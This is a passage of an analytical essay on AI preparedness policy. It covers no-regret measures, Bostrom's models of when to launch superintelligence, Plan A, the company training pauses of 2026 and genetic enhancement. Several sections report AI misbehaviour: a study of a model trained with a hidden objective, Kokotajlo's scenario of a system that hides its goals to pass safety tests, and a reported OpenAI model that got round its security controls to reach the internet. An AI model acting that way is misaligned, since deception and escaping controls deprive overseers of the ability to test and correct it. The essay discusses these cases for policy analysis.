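The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock set almost no limit on the money, effort and political capital that governments should put into it. They think only harm to innovation should hold governments back. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being a waste of money, a 5% chance of some positive impact on the most important invention in history would justify its cost "a thousand times over".

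This doesn't follow. If a measure has a 5% chance of working, success must be worth 20 times the cost to break even and 20,000 times the cost to repay it a thousandfold. For CAISI, at $84 million a year, those sums are $1.7 billion and $1.7 trillion. Better tests might well be worth the first sum in an intelligence explosion. To be worth the second, CAISI would have to play a real part in averting a catastrophe, which "some positive impact" doesn't guarantee. Advocates of rival projects can cite the same stakes, and political capital is scarce. Winter and Bullock themselves report that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023.

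Most of the listed measures are cheap enough to defend without this argument. Suppose CAISI's work would be worth only half its cost without a singularity, and the chance of a singularity is 10%. The full budget is then justified if the work would be worth more than about $460 million a year in a singularity, or five and a half times its cost.

Winter and Bullock concede that their policies "would mostly be redundant" if AI progress levels off and it becomes clear that transformative systems are not coming. The benefit without a singularity, b, is therefore small for most of the package, so most of it is a hedge and depends on their first assumption.

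The concession is probably too sweeping. If progress stopped tomorrow, models that can find thousands of software flaws would still exist, and governments would still have reasons to test them and to hear about accidents. But the reserve staff and the most expensive security measures would be unnecessary. The package is better described as a small set of no-regret measures plus a larger hedge.

Measures like these can be useful on any timeline but insufficient on a short one. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, writes that Fist and colleagues' recommendations would give countries, especially the United States, more options. But a government can't use a preparation until it is finished, and Winter and Bullock's fourth assumption is that the institutions take years to build. If takeoff began within a year or so, a reporting rule or an emergency plan could be ready in time, but a fully staffed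 agency probably could not. The Great Refactor, which aims to finish before 2030, might also be too late.

### Objections from both sides

Critics who distrust regulators worry that officials with more capacity to act will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock reply that their list contains no power to ban anything, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. That supervision can restrain an overzealous agency, but it can also drive out the experts the strategy needs. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, so the president can now dismiss its members at will. One reader of Bullock's article thinks this will make it very hard to build an expert staff.

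Flexible rules also shift decisions from legislatures to officials, which may be undemocratic. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this trade-off, but they think an unprepared government is more likely to do something worse in a panic. Their example is the secret state-run AI project that the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts.

They worry most that a government would entrench itself by abusing its new capacity. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. For this reason they left wider emergency powers off their list. They would also like laws that bar officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

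The strategy understandably leaves out emergency powers, but this makes it weakest in a fast takeoff, when it would be most valuable. If takeoff lasted only weeks, officials would learn of the danger quickly but might have no legal power to act. Congress could pass narrow powers in advance, with a short expiry date and court review, which would be less open to abuse than a general emergency law. Without something like that, B should be lower for a fast takeoff than Winter and Bullock's language suggests.

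Another objection is that private bodies could do the job. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has proposed private regulators for AI, as have Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Winter and Bullock like the idea but observe that both proposals need a competent public office to license and supervise the regulators. A group of companies also can't force a reckless competitor to obey its standards.

Advocates of immediate, strict rules think the strategy does too little. Winter and Bullock disagree with these advocates about the rules, but argue that they should still support the measures, because the measures can pass now and a treaty against frontier AI can't.

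A government must still decide when to use the options it has kept open, which another reader of Bullock's article calls the harder problem. Fist and colleagues suggest that CAISI write down in advance which risks are unacceptable and what should happen if a company's research exceeds those limits. This seems right if, as Ord argues, nobody can establish that an intelligence explosion is under way.

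### Preparations that cannot wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that keeping options open is a poor strategy when the best option is about to disappear. It is responding to people who think only alignment matters because aligned superintelligence could solve everything else. The paper accepts that some work should wait. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, extra searching by hand now matters only until that happens. But other problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, people could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and they would then control the more capable AI that came later.

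Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. For example, the essay describes a deal in which the United States and China each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if they develop superintelligence first. A country that prefers a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them has a reason to sign, but loses that reason once it has won. The winner might break its promise, so the deal would do little unless each side could check and enforce the other's compliance. Fist and colleagues want more research on how one country could verify what another is doing with its AI chips. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people work in this field.

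Forethought also recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries, designing laws for property in space and for digital beings, and removing rules that make it hard for officials to use advanced AI. Removing those rules would be useful even in ordinary times, since slow procurement wastes money, and so would AI tools that check facts or improve forecasts. Laws about the rights of digital beings have little use unless such beings exist, so designing them now is a hedge, but a few philosophers and lawyers can begin the work for very little money.

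RAND's researchers have focused on surviving the transition. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and to preserve its leaders' long-term options. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on exercises about a crisis involving cyberattacks. Participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan. Such exercises are good evidence of what officials lack, though they can't show that having it would have been enough. A response plan is one of the few preparations a government could finish within months.

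### The same measures without the singularity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most of the reasoning behind the singularity hypothesis. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform economies over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work even after a new method is available. They also doubt that greater intelligence would give an AI system the power to escape human control.

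Yet many of their recommendations also appear on Winter and Bullock's list. They want more technical expertise in government, accident reporting, whistleblower protection, early-warning systems, and help for defenders to adopt AI. They call this approach "resilience", meaning that society should be able to absorb and recover from harm it fails to prevent. They argue that defences often work best outside the model. A system that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but an email filter has more information to use.

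Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a singularity but recommend these measures anyway, which is better evidence that the measures are no-regret than Winter and Bullock's own arguments. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also makes resilience and risk management core parts of a competitive American strategy.

The agreement has limits. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose efforts to stop powerful models from spreading. They think such efforts would concentrate AI in a few companies and make society more fragile, because one failure would then affect everybody. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion is more likely to accept that risk to keep dangerous systems away from people who would misuse them. People who agree on a measure may also disagree about how much to spend on it. A sceptic might support a modest budget for CAISI but see no reason for an unlimited one, so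 the singularity hypothesis matters most when deciding whether to spend more than that modest amount.

### Does this work distract from present harms?

Critics have long complained that talk of superintelligence distracts from harm AI already does. In 2023 the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered an open letter about the dangers of advanced AI by pointing to exploited workers, fake images and text, and the growing power of a few companies. They thought warnings about imaginary "digital minds" helped those companies avoid responsibility for what they were already doing.

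Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this complaint in experiments with about 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that members of the public can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about legislators and funders, who have limited time and money and so find it harder to avoid choosing between the two.

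Present problems seem to get most of the attention in government. The Federation of American Scientists reports that American efforts are fragmented and mostly directed at today's systems. Many of the cheaper measures address both present problems and future risks. If the law defines an incident broadly enough, an incident report can reveal a biased medical system as well as an uncontrolled one. The FRONTIER Act's reports concern critical safety incidents, so someone who cares about present harms has good reason to ask for a wider definition. Pure hedges compete much more directly with work on present problems, since money for the rights of digital beings can't also pay for an investigation of hiring software.

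### Alignment research and the risk of speeding up AI

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to find out what it is doing and why. Both kinds of research have ordinary uses, because people want AI systems that follow instructions and make fewer mistakes. But companies will pay for much of that work. Government money is most useful where a company would spend too little, for instance because rivals could copy a safety method or because other people would suffer most of the harm from an accident.

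The neglected research deals mainly with systems that know more than their supervisors or that hide their aims. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This suggests that outside evaluators need much more access than ordinary customers have. The experiment doesn't show that the methods would work on a superhuman system whose aims nobody had deliberately trained into it.

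Later systems may be very different from today's, so p should include the chance that today's research still applies to them. If the chance of a singularity is 20% and the chance that a project still applies is one in four, the project has a 5% chance of being useful. If it has no ordinary benefit, it has to be worth 20 times its cost when it works, instead of the five times implied by the 20% chance alone.

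A more serious criticism is that safety research can speed up AI. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training then favours the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which brought far more money into AI.

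Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method, defended it in 2023. He argued that it had only a modest effect on the speed of AI progress, partly because others would soon have done something similar. He also thought that holding it back would have hidden how capable the models already were, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. Nobody can check what would have happened, and Christiano was judging his own work. His argument that others would soon have done something similar also reduces the credit the research deserves for safety. If rivals would have found the method a year later, the research mainly brought both its good and bad effects forward by a year.

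The threshold formula leaves out this effect. Suppose a project lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point but brings takeoff forward by three months. It does more good than harm only if each lost month of preparation raises that chance by less than a third of a percentage point. Losing a month does more harm when governments would have used it to harden software and train staff, so the case against research that speeds up AI grows stronger as governments prepare more seriously.

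Funders can reduce the problem by choosing projects carefully. A 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, so a project that raises such a score may only be making the model more capable. Tests for hidden aims, better monitoring and protection against theft add less to a model's capability than new training methods do, but they can still speed up AI indirectly by making companies confident enough to release a system sooner.

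## Whether to speed up or slow down AI development

People who worry that safety research speeds up AI assume that faster development is worse. Bostrom (2026) questions this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligent AI might prevent most of those deaths.

Neither speeding up nor slowing down AI development is a no-regret policy. If superintelligence would be safe and could end all deaths at once, a ten-year delay would lose about 620 million lives at the present death rate. If it would kill everyone, building it without delay would lose more than 8 billion. Suppose that ten years of extra work would remove the danger completely. Counting only people alive today, the delay then saves lives on average if the chance of catastrophe is above 620 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 7.5%. Minimax regret favours the delay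 whatever the chance, because it compares only the largest possible losses, 620 million lives with the delay and more than 8 billion without it. But someone who puts the chance at 1% would be giving up 620 million lives to avoid an expected loss of 82 million.

### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Critics of the race to build superintelligence often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will do so before long.

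His simplest model has two options, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, he gives the average person another 40 years. If the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

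(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%.

The threshold is so high because the model assumes a 1,400-year life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The model also treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as valuable as a 40-year one. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, and his later models give each additional year less value than the one before. This makes the best policy more cautious, but not dramatically.

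### How long to wait for safer AI

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom goes on to ask how long it is worth waiting while researchers make AI safer. The trade-off is easiest to see in a simplified case. Suppose that:

- 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years.
- The chance that the launch kills everyone starts at 40% and falls by 10% of its current value each year.
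- Life before the launch counts for nothing, so all that matters is living until the launch and surviving it.

At the start, waiting another year lowers the risk by 10% of 40%, or 4 percentage points. It also brings a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch and missing a 60% chance of success, an expected loss of 1.5 points, so waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to 20%, another year gains 2 points and loses 2.5% of 80%, which is also 2 points. The best time to launch is therefore when the risk reaches 20%, after about 7 years. In general, with a death rate of m and a rate of safety progress of r, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to m/(m + r).

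| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Chance of living until the launch and surviving it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 7 | 20% | 67% |
| 20 | 5% | 57% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 29% |

Bostrom's full formula, which does count life before the launch, gives 7.3 years for the same numbers.

The best wait before launching AI is longest when safety research reduces the risk at an intermediate rate. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 71%, so someone who starts at 40% should launch at once. If the risk halves every year, the best wait from 40% is about three and a half years, because most of the safety work is soon done.

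Discounting can make the best launch date later or earlier. Someone who values benefits 3% less for each year they have to wait should launch after 9.2 years instead of 7.3, because the centuries of extra life are mostly far away and so count for less. But if life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the same discount rate moves the best date from 7.1 years to 4.6, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

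The assumed death rate matters more than either of these. Bostrom gets 2.5% by treating a person with 40 years left as equally likely to die in each of them, but most people die old. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the simplified case gives a launch after about 17 years, at 7% risk. The death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, so the right delay is somewhat shorter than 17 years, but still much longer than 7.

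The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should accept any risk below 50%, and so should want an immediate launch in this example. Bostrom infers that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that a policy that prioritizes the worst-off should move faster. But Haggstrom, writing at 58 in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for acceleration abhorrent and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

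### A pause at the last stage

So far, safety has improved at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it will improve fastest just after someone has built a system capable of superintelligence but before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use it to help with the research. He imagines some weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years before wide deployment, and in some it is worth hurrying to reach that point.

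This advice depends on being able to hold a very capable system safely while people study it. In another version of the model, researchers run a series of tests, and the system fails each one with a probability equal to its true risk, so a dangerous system tends to fail repeatedly. But Kokotajlo, in his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, says that a system that understands its situation might realise that its goals differ from its makers' and hide this until it no longer has to. It would then pass the tests, and the pause would give its makers false confidence.

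Safety also depends on more than the AI system. Nielsen (2026) points out in *Which Future?* that people defend themselves against many new technologies by changing institutions, which takes time however quickly scientists make discoveries. The United States spends more than $300 billion a year protecting itself from fire with building codes, materials and alarms, rather than by making safer matches. If AI makes discoveries a hundred times faster, some will be dangerous, and even an AI that does exactly what its users ask could find new weapons before anyone has built defences. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help counter such weapons. If Nielsen is right, a safety test on the AI system measures only part of the risk.

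### Counting future generations

All of Bostrom's timing models count only the people alive now. He set aside what would be best for humanity in the long run, and says in a note at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he may never return to it. His 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* instead supports delay if it makes extinction less likely. If humanity could spread through space and last for billions of years, a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of that future, so it would be worth accepting to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

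In the simplified case, someone who cares only about humanity's survival would hurry only because something else, such as a nuclear war, might destroy humanity before the launch. Suppose the chance of this is 0.1% a year. Replacing the 2.5% death rate with 0.1% gives a launch after about 37 years, at 1% risk. A 50-year wait, the worst row of the table for people alive today, would be better for humanity's survival than a 20-year wait. But 37 years is far less than ten million years. Very long delays make sense only if they keep reducing the risk, and in this example almost all of the risk is gone within a few decades.

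In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones, whose theory of research underlies the growth models, studied the related question of how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause human extinction. In a simple version, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual consumption. If they value it at six times their consumption today, running the AI is worthwhile now, but the multiple rises as people get richer, because extra money means less to them.

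How long Jones's planner runs the AI depends heavily on how quickly well-being rises with consumption. If well-being grows with the logarithm of consumption, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. If well-being levels off faster, in line with −1/consumption, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Bostrom notes that the planner accepts much greater risks if AI also lowers mortality. So the case for taking large risks depends more on longer lives than on greater wealth.

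### Objections to counting only the living

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argues that the paper's assumptions determine its answer, since of course humanity should gamble on AI if only living people matter and only AI can give them very long lives. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the focus on living people as the whole truth about ethics, but sees value in working out what follows from one part of a complicated morality. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

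A better objection applies even if only living people count. Many of them want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue, and counting only their own remaining years leaves out most of this. Bostrom answers that love for children favours waiting while love for elderly parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. His answer doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue, which he leaves for a different analysis.

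Another commenter points out that some outcomes are worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls a superintelligence. Bostrom's models include only death and success, so they overstate the case for haste if such outcomes are at all likely.

Slowing ageing may be another way to save lives. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence at a smaller risk of death than they now face over ten years. He considers this more likely if superintelligence is still decades away. Even so, research on ageing is one of the few policies that people on both sides can support, because it saves lives directly and would reduce the number of deaths during a delay.

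### A ban, Plan A and the case against slowing

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure that supports it and on research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty would have no end date, although Bostrom says they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically enhanced researchers. They think disaster is almost certain with anything like present methods. In Bostrom's own model, the best choice is never to launch if the risk is extremely high and safety research barely reduces it. Their disagreement with Bostrom is therefore less about whose lives count than about how dangerous AI is and whether research can make it safe.

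Kokotajlo's group proposes a long delay instead. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments agree to put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that this would give society more time to prepare. The plan has four principles:

- Governments buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion.
- AI companies publish how they train their models and what their research computers are doing.
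- AI spreads widely, so that no company or country has a monopoly.
- If the deal collapses, the countries destroy the data centres they have built since it began.

The last principle deals with the computing power that companies would keep adding during any pause. If the agreement broke down after some years, they could restart the race with ten or a hundred times as much as before, and the intelligence explosion would be faster than if nobody had paused.

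Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the countries could check each other's compliance, because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in data centres too large to hide. They expect the first inspection hardware to cost less than $10 billion. They see only a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A, and Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do.

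On his figures, the plan would still be worthwhile for people alive today. He thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people under present conditions, so the plan would cut the risk by about 35 percentage points. A ten-year delay needs to cut it by only about 7.5 points to be worthwhile. The delay would also do less harm than this threshold assumes, because the plan allows AI as good as top human experts by the mid-2030s, which could speed up medicine greatly. But someone who puts the present risk at 5% can't expect any plan to cut it by 7.5 points.

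The most common objection to Plan A, and the one its loudest critics make according to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is that superintelligence isn't coming any time soon, so there is no reason to make large sacrifices to delay it. Others accept that it may come but reject the special weight reformers give to extinction. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that AI should be judged with the same tools as housing, medicine or war, and rejects the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*.

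Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could make things worse, even for people who want one:

- It could come too early, achieve nothing, and make people less willing to pause when it matters.
- An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects.
- Development could shift to the least cooperative countries.
- A world body strong enough to enforce a ban could turn into a tyranny, or the ban could become permanent.

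Plan A's openness and its limits on both countries are meant to prevent some of these problems. A reader of the plan's announcement doubts that the politics would work. The reader thinks a government convinced that superintelligence was near and dangerous would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands and negotiate with China.

Kokotajlo also supports steps that don't require a treaty. One is to limit the share of its computing power a company may use for research, for example to 20%, with the rest serving customers. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects a slowdown in the United States to slow Chinese developers too, since they build largely on American advances.

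### The pauses of 2026

Some heads of AI companies say they would prefer to go more slowly. Clark, in *Import AI 458* (2026), writes that a way to slow AI "elegantly" would probably be good, but that commercial and national rivalries stand in the way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026 and returned to the subject in a second essay on 30 November. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have now held back training, though they give different reasons.

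Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got round its security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work.

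One company paused after a visible failure, and the other paused because it judged that it wasn't ready. No law forced either company to stop. If this pattern continues, a danger that builds without an obvious incident will slow only the companies that choose to look for it.

Amodei proposes stronger laws under which companies would assess risks before training a model and before using it internally, independent experts would work inside the companies, and a regulator could block the release of a model that is too dangerous. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI replied the same day by proposing adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Such limits would require a way to measure that gap, and existing tests already measure the best models poorly.

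Anthropic is also trying a speed limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research that makes later models more capable. By Ord's argument about generation times, any fixed minimum wait rules out a mathematical singularity if everyone observes it. But a 14-day minimum would still allow up to 26 generations a year. If a new model now takes six months, the wait adds about 8% to the cycle. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, which would add a third to a half. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors.

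Bostrom considers a pause by the leading company relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. The pause can therefore last only as long as the company's lead. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company acting alone could manage the shortest pauses that Bostrom's models favour, but a pause of several years would require its rivals to agree, including those in China.

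## Genetic selection and editing for higher intelligence

Some people who want a long halt to AI development hope to use the time to raise smarter researchers. Parents can already choose among their embryos by predicted intelligence, but the gains are small. Much larger gains would require technology that doesn't yet work in humans, and the children would then need about two decades to grow up.

### How embryo selection works

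Embryo selection adds some steps to in vitro fertilisation (IVF):

1. Doctors give a woman hormones that make several eggs mature at once, then collect the eggs and fertilise them in a laboratory.
2. A few days later, an embryologist removes some cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads their DNA.
3. A company calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, which is a prediction of a trait made by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people.
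4. The parents decide which embryo the clinic should transfer to the womb first. The clinic freezes the others in case the first doesn't lead to a birth.

If the parents pick the embryo with the highest score, the average gain over picking one at random is

expected gain = i × r × σ

The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations the best embryo in a batch lies above the batch's average. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The within-family correlation, r, measures how well the score predicts differences between siblings, from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. σ is the standard deviation of the trait among children of the same parents. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the whole population. About half of the variance lies within families, so σ is about 15/√2, or 10.6 points.

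If r is 0.44, the gain from five embryos is 1.16 × 0.44 × 10.6, or 5.4 points, and the gain from ten is 7.2 points. Doubling the number of embryos adds less than two points because each extra embryo is less likely than the one before to beat the best so far.

These are averages, and the score does not account for most of the differences in IQ between siblings. On the same assumptions, a child picked from five embryos has only about a 64% chance of having a higher IQ than a sibling from a randomly chosen embryo.

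### How good the scores are

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated the possible IQ gains before anyone had a useful genetic score for intelligence. They assumed that genetic influences on IQ have a standard deviation of 7.5 points among one couple's embryos, and that parents could identify the best embryo perfectly. With ten embryos, the gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. They expected selection on its own to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the following 50 years.

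Herasight, an American company that sells embryo scores, has since reported a within-family correlation of about 0.44 with general cognitive ability. Among 4,642 pairs of British siblings, a sibling whose score was one population standard deviation higher did 0.355 standard deviations better, on average, on a 13-question reasoning test. The test takes a few minutes and measures ability imprecisely, with a reliability of 0.607, so Herasight's researchers divided 0.355 by the square root of the reliability and got 0.46. A smaller group of American children and a different statistical method gave between 0.41 and 0.44.

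The 0.44 therefore refers to the ability behind the test results, which nobody can observe directly. The correction is standard, and it makes sense for embryos because genes affect a child's ability but not lucky guesses. However, Herasight's employees, who own shares in the company, wrote the paper and kept the details of the score secret. One of the journal's reviewers wanted to reject the paper unless they disclosed the details. The editor published it with a note that nobody outside the company can verify the score's accuracy.

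Independent researchers are more cautious. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* reports that scores can explain up to 18% of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes. But most studies compare unrelated people, which can make the effects of a family's circumstances look like the effects of genes. If educated parents pass on both certain genetic variants and a house full of books, the variants will predict test results even if only the books matter. That prediction doesn't help parents choose between embryos that would grow up in the same house. According to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence*, these family-level effects are strongest for cognitive and educational traits. Herasight found that its score was only about 12% weaker in comparisons between siblings, but acknowledges that another dataset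 has shown a larger loss. Oxley (2024) concludes that scores for intelligence are useful in research but that their value elsewhere is "yet to be demonstrated".

The most detailed criticism is in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, which simulates 100,000 families. It starts from an estimate that common genetic variants explain 14% of the variance in IQ within families. No score built from those variants could have a correlation with IQ within families above √0.14, or 0.37, so selecting among ten embryos could not add more than about 6 points. The best public score at the time explained 4.9% of the variance and would have added about 3.5 points. For comparison, according to the essay, the same person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by an average of 8 points.

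The 14% limit applies to test results, and Herasight's uncorrected correlation of 0.355 explains 12.6% of the variance in those. Its correlation of 0.44, which corresponds to 19% of the variance, is a corrected figure and can't be compared directly with the limit. Even so, 12.6% would be 90% of the theoretical maximum, which would be surprising, so either the limit is too low or the company's result is somewhat inflated. The two sides' estimates of the gain from selecting among ten embryos differ by only about one IQ point. They disagree much more about whether a gain of 6 or 7 points would matter.

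The table shows how the gain in IQ points grows with the number of embryos.

| Embryos | Selection intensity | Public score (r = 0.22) | Herasight's score (r = 0.44) | Shulman and Bostrom's perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 11.7 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.6 | 15.1 | 24.3 |

Parents would usually gain less than this. Herasight built its score from the DNA of people of European ancestry, and the score predicts less well for others. In the American study, its effect was 66% as strong among African American children and 59% as strong among East Asian American children, although the second group had only 136 children. The 7.2-point gain from ten embryos would fall to about 4.8 points for the first group and 4.2 for the second.

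Many embryos also never become babies. Suppose a couple has five embryos, each with a 50% chance of leading to a birth, and the clinic transfers them in order of their scores until one succeeds. Because the child will sometimes come from the second or third choice, the average selection intensity falls from 1.16 to 0.66, and the gain falls from 5.4 points to about 3. The couple also has a 3% chance of having no child.

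Real patients can gain even less. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the writer Gwern Branwen modelled two groups of IVF patients, allowing for losses from abnormal embryos, freezing, failed transfers and miscarriages. He estimated that the best score available in 2016 would have gained them only 0.39 and 0.68 points. Herasight's correlation is about 2.4 times as high as that score's, so the same patients would now gain roughly 0.9 to 1.6 points.

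### What larger gains would need

The supply of eggs limits ordinary selection more than the quality of the scores does. Biologists hope to get round this with in vitro gametogenesis, which turns skin or blood cells into stem cells, and the stem cells into eggs. It already works in mice, but in November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge wrote in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* that nobody had yet managed it in humans. Two months earlier, a team in Oregon had made human eggs by a different method, putting the nuclei of skin cells into donor eggs, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

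With lab-made eggs, a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos. At Herasight's correlation, the best of 1,000 would gain about 15 IQ points. But a laboratory would have to test every embryo, and Branwen expects the cost of testing to exceed the extra benefit once the number of embryos is somewhere in the hundreds.

Repeated selection could produce much larger gains. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would turn the best embryos back into stem cells, make eggs and sperm from those, and fertilise them to produce a new batch. They could fit several human generations into a year or so without anyone being born. Five rounds that each added 7.2 points would add 36 in total, but the real gain would be lower because selection uses up the variation it depends on and the score becomes less accurate with each round. Branwen guessed that the first such embryos would cost between $1 million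 and $100 million and might be decades away. The children might have little genetic connection to the couple who raised them.

Another approach is to edit the DNA of a single embryo directly. Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison for it. He was trying to alter one gene, but a large change in intelligence would need many edits because each variant has a tiny effect. Suppose that each edit adds 0.1 IQ points and has an independent 1% chance of damaging something else. A gain of 10 points would then need 100 edits, and the chance that none of them caused damage would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

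Editing embryos for higher intelligence also requires knowing which variants cause it. A polygenic score can predict well from variants that merely sit near the causal ones, but editing those nearby variants would not raise intelligence. At the end of 2025, Millidge still considered reliable editing at many sites a major challenge. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have put money into Preventive, a start-up that studies embryo editing to prevent disease.

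Whatever the method, a very large increase in intelligence would take people beyond the range of the data. Researchers have estimated the effects of genetic variants in ordinary people, and hardly anyone has an IQ above 160, so they can't check whether the effects still add up in a child with thousands of favourable variants, or whether the combination is healthy.

Millidge describes a plan to enhance 10 million children a year. At $100,000 each, this would cost $1 trillion a year, roughly what companies spend on data centres. It would require artificial wombs as well as lab-made eggs, and he expects these technologies to take 15 to 30 years to develop. Including the time for the children to grow up and do their work, he estimates a total of 40 to 50 years. A small programme could start sooner because it wouldn't need artificial wombs, but the children would take just as long to grow up.

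### Would more intelligent people lower the risk from AI?

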